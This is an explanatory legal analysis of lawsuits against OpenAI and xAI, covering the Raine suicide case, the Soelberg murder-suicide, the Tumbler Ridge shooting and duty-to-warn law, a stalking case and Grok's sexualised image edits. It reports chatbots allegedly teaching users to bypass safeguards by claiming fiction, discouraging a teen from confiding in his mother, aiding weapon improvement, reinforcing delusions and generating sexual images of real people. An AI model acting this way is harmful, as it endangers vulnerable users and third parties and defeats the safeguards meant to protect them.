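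One exchange from March supports both sides. ChatGPT told Adam that it could help if he was asking about suicide for a piece of writing, and that it was there for him if he was asking for personal reasons. It did not answer his next question and gave him crisis resources instead. He replied that he was building a character, and it answered in detail. Edelson PC says that ChatGPT had taught him the workaround. This was still literally a jailbreak, because he gave a false reason to get an answer the model had just withheld. But it took him one sentence, while the British government's testers needed over seven hours to get past the best safeguards they compared. In many other messages he disguised nothing, and he sent photographs of his injuries. The sealed transcripts should show which kind of message was more typical.

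The facts of the 100 referrals are less disputed than they seem. Edelson PC accepts that ChatGPT answered Adam's most urgent messages with gentle suggestions to get help, but complains that it then carried on. OpenAI treats the referrals as evidence of care. They are also evidence that the system repeatedly detected the danger, and suggesting help while carrying on did not deal with it.

### How California's misuse defence works

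The misuse defence is part of strict product liability law, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. California judges explain this law to jurors using standard instructions known as CACI.

The injured side must first produce evidence that the injury happened while someone was using the product in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*. It must also show a design defect. Under California's two tests, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines say that GPT-4o fails both tests.

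Once the injured side has made this initial showing, the maker must prove that the injury resulted from misuse. Foreseeable misuse doesn't excuse the maker. A furniture company knows that people will stand on its kitchen chairs, even though it doesn't intend them to. If a chair collapses under a standing adult, the company can't escape liability by pointing to a label that forbids standing. The company can strengthen the design once for all buyers instead of relying on a label that only works if every buyer is careful every time.

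For a complete defence, the maker has to prove much more. The instruction quoted in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources* requires misuse "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", which the jury should "therefore" consider the sole cause of the harm. The misuse counts as the sole cause because it was not reasonably foreseeable, so jurors are not meant to compare two causes and name the bigger one. Using the kitchen chair to prop up a car might qualify.

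Misuse can still reduce the award if it was a substantial factor in the harm but not the sole cause. Jurors may then consider it when they compare the fault of the injured person or of third persons, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence*.

The instruction also requires that someone misused the product after it left the maker's possession, which fits a chatbot badly. Unlike a chair that has been sold, ChatGPT stays on OpenAI's servers, so the company could have stepped in during each of the conversations it now calls misuse.

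OpenAI may try to avoid these rules altogether. Its court filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service", not a product, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In 2023 a California trial court dismissed a design claim against Facebook's owner because it thought the platform was more like a service. The same year, a federal court in California considered each feature of several social media platforms separately, much as Judge Conway later did in *Garcia*. If OpenAI wins this point, it would no longer face strict liability or the demanding test for misuse. The Raines would still have their negligence claims, but they would have to prove carelessness, and the jury could still reduce damages for Adam's own fault.

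### A ban and a filter as evidence

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", according to the part of the filing that PC Gamer quotes. A company that prohibits conduct or builds classifiers to detect it has usually anticipated that it could happen.

The Model Spec of February 2025, published before Adam's death, is also evidence of foresight. It warned that the assistant might cause harm by following a user's instructions, and its first example was providing instructions for self-harm. OpenAI can therefore hardly call it extraordinary that a distressed user asked for such instructions. Adam's story about a character is also hard to call a surprise, since ChatGPT had allegedly suggested the idea. Four months after he died, the company admitted that safeguards weaken in long conversations. This admission is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew before his death,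 although the company said it had learned this "over time".

A company whose product talks to hundreds of millions of people can expect some of them to be suicidal, whether or not it writes a policy about them. Its safeguards are therefore not the only evidence that it could foresee the danger. If they were, companies could fairly object that using safeguards against them rewards rivals that never built any. But a rival with no filter could have foreseen the same danger and would have done less about it.

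In the negligence claims, the jury must decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and the ban, training, classifiers and referrals all support its case. The Raines answer that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce song lyrics or copyrighted books, so OpenAI could have stopped the conversations about suicide too. The comparison shows that hard refusals were technically possible, but ending the conversation might not have been wise, because someone in crisis may need the chatbot to respond. ChatGPT could instead have withheld information about methods while continuing to talk, which OpenAI's rules already seemed to require.

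The 377 flagged messages are harder for OpenAI to explain. A furniture company is never told that a particular 16-year-old is standing on a particular chair. OpenAI's systems held roughly that kind of information about Adam for months, and the Raines say it led to no action. Discovery may show whether anyone at the company saw it.

Since the lawsuit began, OpenAI has stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, TechSpot reported. California doesn't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. The Raines' jury might therefore be allowed to consider the change when deciding the strict liability claims but not the negligence claims.

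### Suicide as an intervening cause

OpenAI can also argue that the death was Adam's own act. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, an independent event that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the harm. *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 California appeals court decision, made an exception for a careless defendant who caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to die. The defendant was not liable if the person could still control that impulse. Applied strictly, this rule would require the Raines to prove that their son could not resist the impulse and that OpenAI caused that condition.

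Another precedent that favours OpenAI is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The court reasoned that such duties belong mainly to hospitals and professionals who treat patients. OpenAI could argue that a general-purpose chatbot resembles a hospital even less than a pastor does.

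The parents in *Nally* mainly complained that the pastors had failed to prevent a death, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT made their son's death more likely by explaining methods and by advising him that it was "wise" not to open up to his mother. Courts find a duty more readily when the defendant's own conduct has increased the danger, which is how Judge Conway got past Florida's rule on suicide. OpenAI will also have trouble arguing that the suicide was unforeseeable and so broke the chain of causation, because it built its suicide safeguards to prevent this kind of death.

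The Raines still have to prove causation. California courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a death can have several such factors. ChatGPT could be one of them despite Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI can use those thoughts to argue that he would have died whatever the chatbot had answered. The jury couldn't settle that from the parents' excerpts alone. It would need the complete logs, his medical history and expert witnesses.

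### Terms of use against a minor

OpenAI's terms are a contract, and California generally lets minors cancel their contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies in that period, the heirs or the representative of the estate can cancel instead. OpenAI would therefore struggle to enforce the terms against Adam as it might against an adult.

But the company doesn't need to enforce the contract to use it as evidence. It can argue that the terms gave Adam notice of what ChatGPT was not for, and that he went ahead anyway. The weight of this argument depends on whether he read the terms and on what a jury can reasonably expect of him. California jurors usually judge a minor's carelessness against a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. They would have to decide what such a child would have done in Adam's situation,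 and a clause in the terms of use is little evidence of that.

The rule on parental permission is an even weaker defence. ChatGPT's memory had stored Adam's age, and Edelson PC says that OpenAI neither verified ages nor required a parent's consent before giving a minor access. A company that has the information to enforce its own rule but never does leaves the child to enforce it. TechSpot also mentions a clause against relying on ChatGPT's output as the only source of truth. That is a sensible warning about false information, but the Raines do not complain that ChatGPT misinformed their son.

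### AB 316: the AI is not a separate culprit

California's AB 316, a statute in force since January 1, 2026, bars a different defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI system. Without such a rule, a company might try to describe its model as a rogue employee acting on its own.

AB 316 hardly affects OpenAI's main defence, because the company blames Adam rather than the model. The statute expressly preserves other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability and evidence that other people were at fault. Adam also died before the statute took effect, so the parties could dispute whether it applies to his case.

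AB 316 may matter more when the arguments turn to design. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot say precisely why a generative model makes the choices it does. A defendant could use that remark to argue that no safer design was available, which AB 316 seems to permit, but not to argue that the model acted on its own. Lawyers will probably try to present the argument about autonomy as one about design.

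### Dividing the damages

California reduces an award by the injured person's share of the fault, even if that share is more than half. When the person has died, their share counts against the family's claim. If the victim is a third party, each defendant pays only its own share of the non-economic losses, such as grief and lost companionship, under a rule voters approved in 1986. But the victim's family can collect all of the economic losses, such as lost income and funeral costs, from any one defendant.

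Suppose a jury puts a family's losses at $10 million, with $2 million economic and $8 million non-economic, and finds the company 40% at fault and the user 60%. These figures are invented, and the example assumes nobody else is at fault.

| | The user is the victim | The user harms someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays for economic losses | $0.8 million | $2 million |
| Company pays for non-economic losses | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
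| Company's total | $4 million | $5.2 million |
| The remainder | $6 million, which the family loses | $4.8 million, which the user owes |

The company pays $1.2 million more when the victim is a third party. It can try to recover that sum from the user, but if the user is dead or penniless, the company bears the loss. The family will probably never receive the $4.8 million.

The gap matters more when the company's share is small. At 10% fault, the company would pay $1 million if the user was the victim and $2.8 million if the user hurt someone else. If the jury found the user's misuse so extraordinary that it was the sole cause, the company would pay nothing in either case. OpenAI therefore has good reason to plead both the partial and the complete defence, even though the complete one looks hard to prove.

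Jurors can also assign fault to people outside the lawsuit and to Adam's parents, and any fault assigned to the parents would reduce the damages they recover. This may be why OpenAI drew attention to Adam's statements that people he trusted had ignored him. The Raines can respond with the messages in which ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and from leaving a sign for his family to find. If jurors believe the chatbot helped keep the family uninformed, they are unlikely to blame the parents much for not knowing.

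### The Soelberg cases

Two lawsuits could require courts to apply both columns of the table to the same user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions by agreeing with them. The federal complaint says it convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. These claims don't depend on any jailbreak.

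First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in California state court, represented by Edelson's firm. A jury in that case would weigh OpenAI's fault against that of Soelberg, a third party, whose share is likely to be large because he killed Adams. About three weeks later, Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in San Francisco. In her case, Soelberg's fault would directly reduce his estate's award.

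OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons case because the state case covered the same events. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court stand aside for a substantially similar state case, but only in "exceptional" circumstances (Daily Journal, 2026). Judge Richard Seeborg, who also ruled on the Meta advertising cases, denied the request on April 13, 2026.

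The ruling concerned parallel proceedings and did not decide whether OpenAI is liable for either death. Seeborg wrote that whether the model encouraged harm to others in a way that caused the mother's death "is not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused the son's, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI could therefore win one case and lose the other.

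### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

The Raine and First County Bank cases are now part of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate twelve lawsuits from across California and recommended San Francisco as the site (*Order Re*, 2026). Seven other sets of plaintiffs had made the request, and OpenAI supported it. Matthew Raine and First County Bank objected. The Raines had sued months before the others, so they probably had the most to lose from waiting.

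Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge was assigned, and he barred new discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. He set no trial date and did not rule on misuse, causation or whether ChatGPT is a product. By July 2026 no such lawsuit had gone to trial.

The coordinated cases differ widely. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) breaks down the first eight, using the plaintiffs' motion. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two of the eight involve minors. Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT damaged their mental health. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service would affect every case. A ruling on misuse would be harder to apply to the other cases, because the adults cannot rely on the rules that protect minors, and not all the users tried to get around a safeguard.

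Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco on October 16, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analysed these three that week, along with two other private complaints and eight from state attorneys general.

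## The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State shootings: must a company report a dangerous user?

Adam Raine's parents say that OpenAI's software flagged their son's messages for months but that this led to no action. In Jesse Van Rootselaar's case, people at the company did read flagged conversations and closed her account, but they did not tell the police. Eight months later, on February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Survivors, bereaved families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for not reporting her.

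### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

In a February 26 letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then examined it. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that would have justified a referral to the police. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it had considered alerting the police. Van Rootselaar later used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users did not detect. The company found that account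 only after her name became public.

The two sides disagree about what the reviewers concluded. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team decided the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Thirty new complaints in September added that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. One complaint blames Lehane or his subordinates "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part.

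Whether the investigators made the recommendation matters more legally than who overruled them. If trained staff rated the threat as credible and their superiors rejected that view, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it applied its threshold honestly. If the staff disagreed, a jury might see a hard judgement that turned out badly. The company's internal messages could show which happened if the case reaches discovery.

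### What the plaintiffs claim

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March 2026. The families of seven victims sued in April, and thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. The April and September plaintiffs accuse OpenAI and Sam Altman of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

Courts are likely to treat the complaint that OpenAI failed to report the shooter differently from the complaint about its product. Lawyers for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old with catastrophic injuries, allege that GPT-4o "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts", according to Michigan Public (2026). That claim does not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI read the shooter's messages.

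Two *Mother Jones* articles from this autumn, summarised in CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), support the complaint about the product. ChatGPT reportedly called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on making it work better. It also reportedly told her she could get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT taught him much the same workaround, so OpenAI would find it hard to call her method unforeseeable misuse.

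British Columbia sued OpenAI on September 21. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. It wants to recover its own costs, including those of a new school, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, compared the claim to the province's litigation against opioid makers. Lee, in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, calls failure to warn a real legal theory but a difficult one. Because the province is suing for its own costs, it doesn't have to put a dollar value on grief, but it must still show that OpenAI owed someone a duty.

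### Which country's court

OpenAI first replied that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in Canada. It relied on forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets an American court dismiss a case when a foreign court is clearly better placed to hear it. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. OpenAI also said that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia, and that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state".

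The list also suggests whom OpenAI might blame at trial. If local police, doctors or schools missed warnings of their own, the company can argue that it bears less of the fault.

American courts give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court than to a local plaintiff's, which helps OpenAI. But OpenAI made the disputed decision internally, and its staff and documents are the best evidence of how it did so. OpenAI's argument based on British Columbia's interests also looks weaker now that the province has chosen to sue in California.

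Moving the cases could change how much the plaintiffs can recover. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978, and the cap has since risen with inflation to more than C$400,000. California has no general cap on such damages. The move would also affect how plaintiffs could use Altman's apology of April 23, in which he wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's Apology Act generally prevents plaintiffs from using an apology as evidence of fault. In an American federal court they could probably show it to the jury, although regret over a decision doesn't establish that the law required a different one.

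### More than 1,800 refusals

OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's answers. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI responds that Van Rootselaar complained about the newer versions after a series of cautious replies and wrote that she would switch to another company's AI. Her use then fell by more than 90%.

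These figures are better evidence about the model than about the company. They suggest that refusal training often worked, though a count of refusals means little without a count of the harmful requests that ChatGPT answered. Like the 100 referrals in *Raine*, they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected that something was wrong.

The timing makes this worse for OpenAI. It banned the first account in June 2025, so the autumn conversations presumably took place on the second. If so, ChatGPT was refusing violent requests from a user the company had already banned, though OpenAI says its investigators did not know this at the time. Even without making that connection, they might have noticed a new user whose requests ChatGPT kept refusing. A refusal blocks one answer, but it does not protect anyone outside the conversation unless the company also treats it as a warning.

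### The ruling on the chat logs

OpenAI wanted the court to keep the conversations secret. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco refused and ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints and most of their briefs publicly on December 8. She allowed redactions only for operational advice on making weapons and for references to living third parties. The complete logs remain under seal while the parties negotiate a narrower proposal.

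Corley rejected each of OpenAI's three reasons for secrecy. The company cited the RCMP's investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for sealing. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing, and no person or agency there had claimed a privacy interest. It also cited the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of users' messages, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT.

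Corley also refused the plaintiffs' request to redact potential sexual content involving minors. She said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The user's age is therefore relevant, as it was in *Garcia* and *Raine*, although here the victims were people other than the user.

A less redacted version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss became public on December 7. 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the company had filed the motion weeks earlier. Corley's December 3 order decided what the public may read, but did not decide whether the cases belong in California or whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

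### The duty to warn

In the motion, OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

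American law does not normally require anyone to control a dangerous person or warn others about them. Someone who overhears a threat in a bar, for example, does not have to report it. *Tarasoff* made an exception for therapists, who must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, such as warning the victim or telling the police. Whether the exception could cover a chatbot company depends on three things.

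The duty requires a special relationship between the defendant and either the dangerous person or the victim. A therapist has one with a patient, based on treatment and professional judgement. A chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and has never met any of them. But many users confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist, and OpenAI can block them at any time. Courts can also recognise new kinds of special relationship. In 2018 the California Supreme Court found one between universities and their students, after a student stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory. However, that victim was one of the university's own students, whereas OpenAI had no such tie to the children in Tumbler Ridge.

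The victim must also be identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The child's parents sued because nobody had warned the local police or other parents, but they lost because the threat had no specific target. Published accounts of Van Rootselaar's early conversations describe scenarios of gun violence but no named victim. The plaintiffs could reply that the authorities in *Thompson* had already had the offender in custody, while the RCMP had no way of knowing what she typed. Canadian law may be more favourable to them. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court let a psychiatrist disclose a man's plan to attack prostitutes in one part of Vancouver because they were an identifiable group. The decision permitted disclosure but did not require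 it.

The remaining condition is knowledge, where the plaintiffs' case is strongest. *Tarasoff* covered therapists who recognised the danger or should have under professional standards. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat. OpenAI's staff read the conversations, so the dispute is over how serious those conversations were.

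OpenAI seems to have the better case under *Tarasoff* alone, because the plaintiffs' arguments are weak on two of the three conditions. Their claim about the product is stronger. The California Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that plaintiffs generally need to show a special relationship when a defendant failed to protect them from a danger it had not created. If ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar or helped her with weapons, OpenAI contributed to the danger, and an ordinary duty of care may apply, much as Judge Conway reasoned in *Garcia*.

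The plaintiffs would then have to prove causation. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects causation to decide negligence claims of this kind. A jury would have to decide what the RCMP would have done with a report in June 2025, and whether that would still have made a difference in February.

### Would a company be safer if it never looked?

If liability depends on knowledge, a company that reads its users' conversations takes a legal risk it could avoid by not reading them. American law faced this problem in the 1990s, when a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them. CompuServe, which had not reviewed the content, escaped liability. Congress passed Section 230 partly to keep courts from penalizing services for moderating.

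The Florida State University case shows how the incentive could apply to chatbots. A gunman killed two people on campus in April 2025 after allegedly asking ChatGPT for advice. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's own reviewers had read the shooter's conversations. A rule based only on what employees knew would favour the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs over the Florida family, even if ChatGPT had given both shooters the same answers.

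Federal law on child sexual abuse material relies on knowledge in this way. Online services must report such material once they know about it, but the statute expressly doesn't require them to search for it. Many search anyway, but a company with less public pressure or less money could reasonably decide to avoid finding out.

The plaintiffs might also use the rule that someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. This rule usually applies only if the carelessness increased the danger or someone relied on the protection. People in Tumbler Ridge are unlikely to have relied on OpenAI's monitoring. The plaintiffs could argue that the ban increased the danger by moving Van Rootselaar to an account nobody was watching, but it is hard to see how leaving the first account open would have been safer.

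Judging a company by what it should have known would remove the reward for ignorance, because a firm that never checked its users' conversations could be compared with competitors that did. But it would also push every company to read more of what its users write. A legal claim about the chatbot's answers avoids this problem. If a model helps somebody plan an attack, the defect is in the answer, and the developer can test for it before release without monitoring anybody.

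### The stalking case

A California court faced an easier question in April 2026, because the person in danger was known and was asking for help. A woman sued OpenAI anonymously, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her, produced false clinical reports portraying her as abusive, and encouraged him to send her death threats. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), he had been arrested in January on charges including bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and a mental health facility later released him.

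OpenAI suspended his account on April 8, the day it says it first learned of the situation. She sued the next day. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers the chat logs.

The woman alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger earlier. She says that its software flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and shut it down, but that a human reviewer restored it the next day, even though the logs named people the user was targeting. She also says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, without result. If she is right, this case fits *Tarasoff* better than Tumbler Ridge does, because the logs identified possible victims.

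Kahn could make a temporary order without deciding any of that. Locking one account takes OpenAI almost no effort, doesn't involve the police and protects a person who can explain why she is afraid. But Van Rootselaar got around a ban by using another account, so a lock's effectiveness depends on how well the company can recognise a returning user.

### How many false alarms?

Most dangerous users won't come to a company's attention through a lawsuit, so the company must look for them among all its users. O'Leary put OpenAI's users in the hundreds of millions. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 500 of them, or one in a million, are planning a serious attack. Suppose its software flags 96% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the harmless ones, which is probably better than any existing software can do.

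The software would flag 480 dangerous people and about 500,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flagged person in 1,040 would be dangerous. Human reviewers would then decide which users to report to the police. Strict reviewers would report 80% of the dangerous users they see and 1% of the harmless ones. Lenient reviewers, who report when in doubt, would report 90% and 5%.

| | Strict review | Lenient review |
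|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users reported | 384 | 432 |
| Harmless users reported | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Share of reports that are right | 7% | 1.7% |
| Dangerous users missed | 116 | 68 |

The lenient reviewers catch 48 more dangerous people, but they also report 20,000 more harmless people to the police, more than 400 for each additional dangerous person. This happens because attackers are rare, so better reviewers would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

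The example is a strong argument against a law that requires companies to report every flag. It is a much weaker defense of OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge, where software had already flagged the account and, according to the plaintiffs, trained investigators had flagged it again. By that stage, the odds that the user was dangerous were far higher than one in a million. OpenAI could disclose how many accounts its investigators recommend for referral each year and how many of those recommendations its managers reject, which would show whether more referrals would have overwhelmed the police.

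### The privacy objection

The 5,000 harmless people in the stricter column might include novelists, angry teenagers and people frightened by their own thoughts. Police, possibly armed, could come to their homes because of something they typed in private. People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in chatbots, including those whom a sympathetic answer might have calmed.

Psychotherapy provides some evidence for this last worry. American states adopted different versions of the *Tarasoff* duty at different times, so the economist Griffin Edwards could compare them. He estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn had increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because therapists avoided dangerous patients or patients stopped talking. This is one statistical study, and it concerns therapists and patients rather than companies and users, but it is a reason not to assume that more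 reporting means fewer deaths.

Some critics worry more about intrusion by the state. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times on Bill C-34, a Canadian online safety bill, objects to making chatbot companies intermediaries between their users and the police. It argues that unclear duties, combined with fines of up to 3% of global revenue, push companies to err on the side of caution. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. A company that reads chats for its own reasons is not the state, but it might count as acting for the state if a statute required it to read them.

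The *Tarasoff* court heard much the same objection from psychiatrists, who warned that patients would no longer speak openly, and answered that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Chatbot users also have much weaker confidentiality than therapy patients. Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, warns that companies hold these conversations as records that courts can demand and the company can choose to disclose. OpenAI's software already scans conversations and its staff read the ones the software flags, so a user in Van Rootselaar's position had lost much of their privacy before anyone considered calling the police.

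That reply is convincing for individual cases that human reviewers have judged to be serious, but it doesn't justify collecting more conversations or keeping them longer in the hope of finding such cases. American law makes a similar distinction. Even where the Stored Communications Act applies, it lets a company disclose messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens somebody's life. So the Act would not have stopped OpenAI from reporting an imminent attack, though it didn't require a report.

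### OpenAI's new referral policy and Canada's bill

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. Its reviewers no longer need to find a target, a means and a time in the conversation before they make a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the software's thresholds.

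According to O'Leary, work with experts on the new criteria began "several months" before her letter, which was dated 16 days after the shooting, so at least some of the change seems to have come before the killings. The plaintiffs will probably ask why OpenAI did not use the stricter rules to review accounts it had already banned for violence, which would have numbered far fewer than 500 million.

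OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes what happens after the software's flag and the first human review. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if the risk to others is "imminent and credible". Banned users can appeal. OpenAI also announced a feature letting adults name a trusted contact who may be notified, which could help where a police visit would be excessive.

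All of this is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it again. Kwon said the company's standards leave the hardest decisions to human judgement, which is "not infallible", CFJC Today reported. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only the people who profit from the safety systems are looking at them, and called for independent oversight.

On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would also regulate chatbots. Operators would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour by the chatbot and take emergency measures in a crisis, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. DLA Piper (2026) notes that a new Digital Safety Commission would have substantial powers to investigate compliance with these duties and enforce them. The bill was still before Parliament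 in October, when the justice minister tabled a statement on how it affects Charter rights, including privacy and free expression.

The bill does not require companies to report violent content to the police, although British Columbia asked for this requirement after the shooting. Sharma said that Marc Miller, the federal minister of culture, told her the government wanted reporting guidelines instead, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Unless those guidelines become binding, a company that finds an account like Van Rootselaar's could still decide whether to call the police.

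## Grok on X: when users ask for illegal images and the company blames the users

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on Elon Musk's network X. Musk wrote the next day that the chatbot had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". xAI, the Musk company that developed Grok, gave a different account on July 12, saying that an update had exposed Grok for 16 hours to old instructions not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Users had been able to bait Grok easily because of xAI's own instructions.

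Half a year later, users had Grok edit photographs to undress real people, and the company again blamed the users. The images themselves did the harm, unlike the outputs in the lawsuits over deaths. A sexual image of a real child, who may never have heard of Grok, is generally illegal as soon as it exists.

### Undressing people on request

In late December 2025, X launched a feature for altering images and video. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to show the woman in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture under the original, where she and everyone else could see it. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that most of the targets were women and girls, and that some images placed women in violent or humiliating scenes. Musk laughed at the images at first, and he praised the rise in X's user numbers.

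Many of these requests involved no trick. Grok's users could state what they wanted in one short public sentence, and the chatbot did it. Adam Raine, by contrast, had to say he was building a character before ChatGPT answered him.

xAI had also had an early warning. In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge tried the "spicy" setting of Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, on a scene with Taylor Swift. It produced a video of the singer topless, although the journalist had not asked for nudity.

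### How many images there were

Outside researchers could estimate the scale because Grok posted its pictures publicly. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined about 20,000 pictures from the first days. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated totals for the peak period.

| Who counted | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing |
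| The New York Times | Nine days from December 31 | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images were probably sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from December 29 | About 3 million of 4.6 million images were sexualised, about 23,000 of them images of children |

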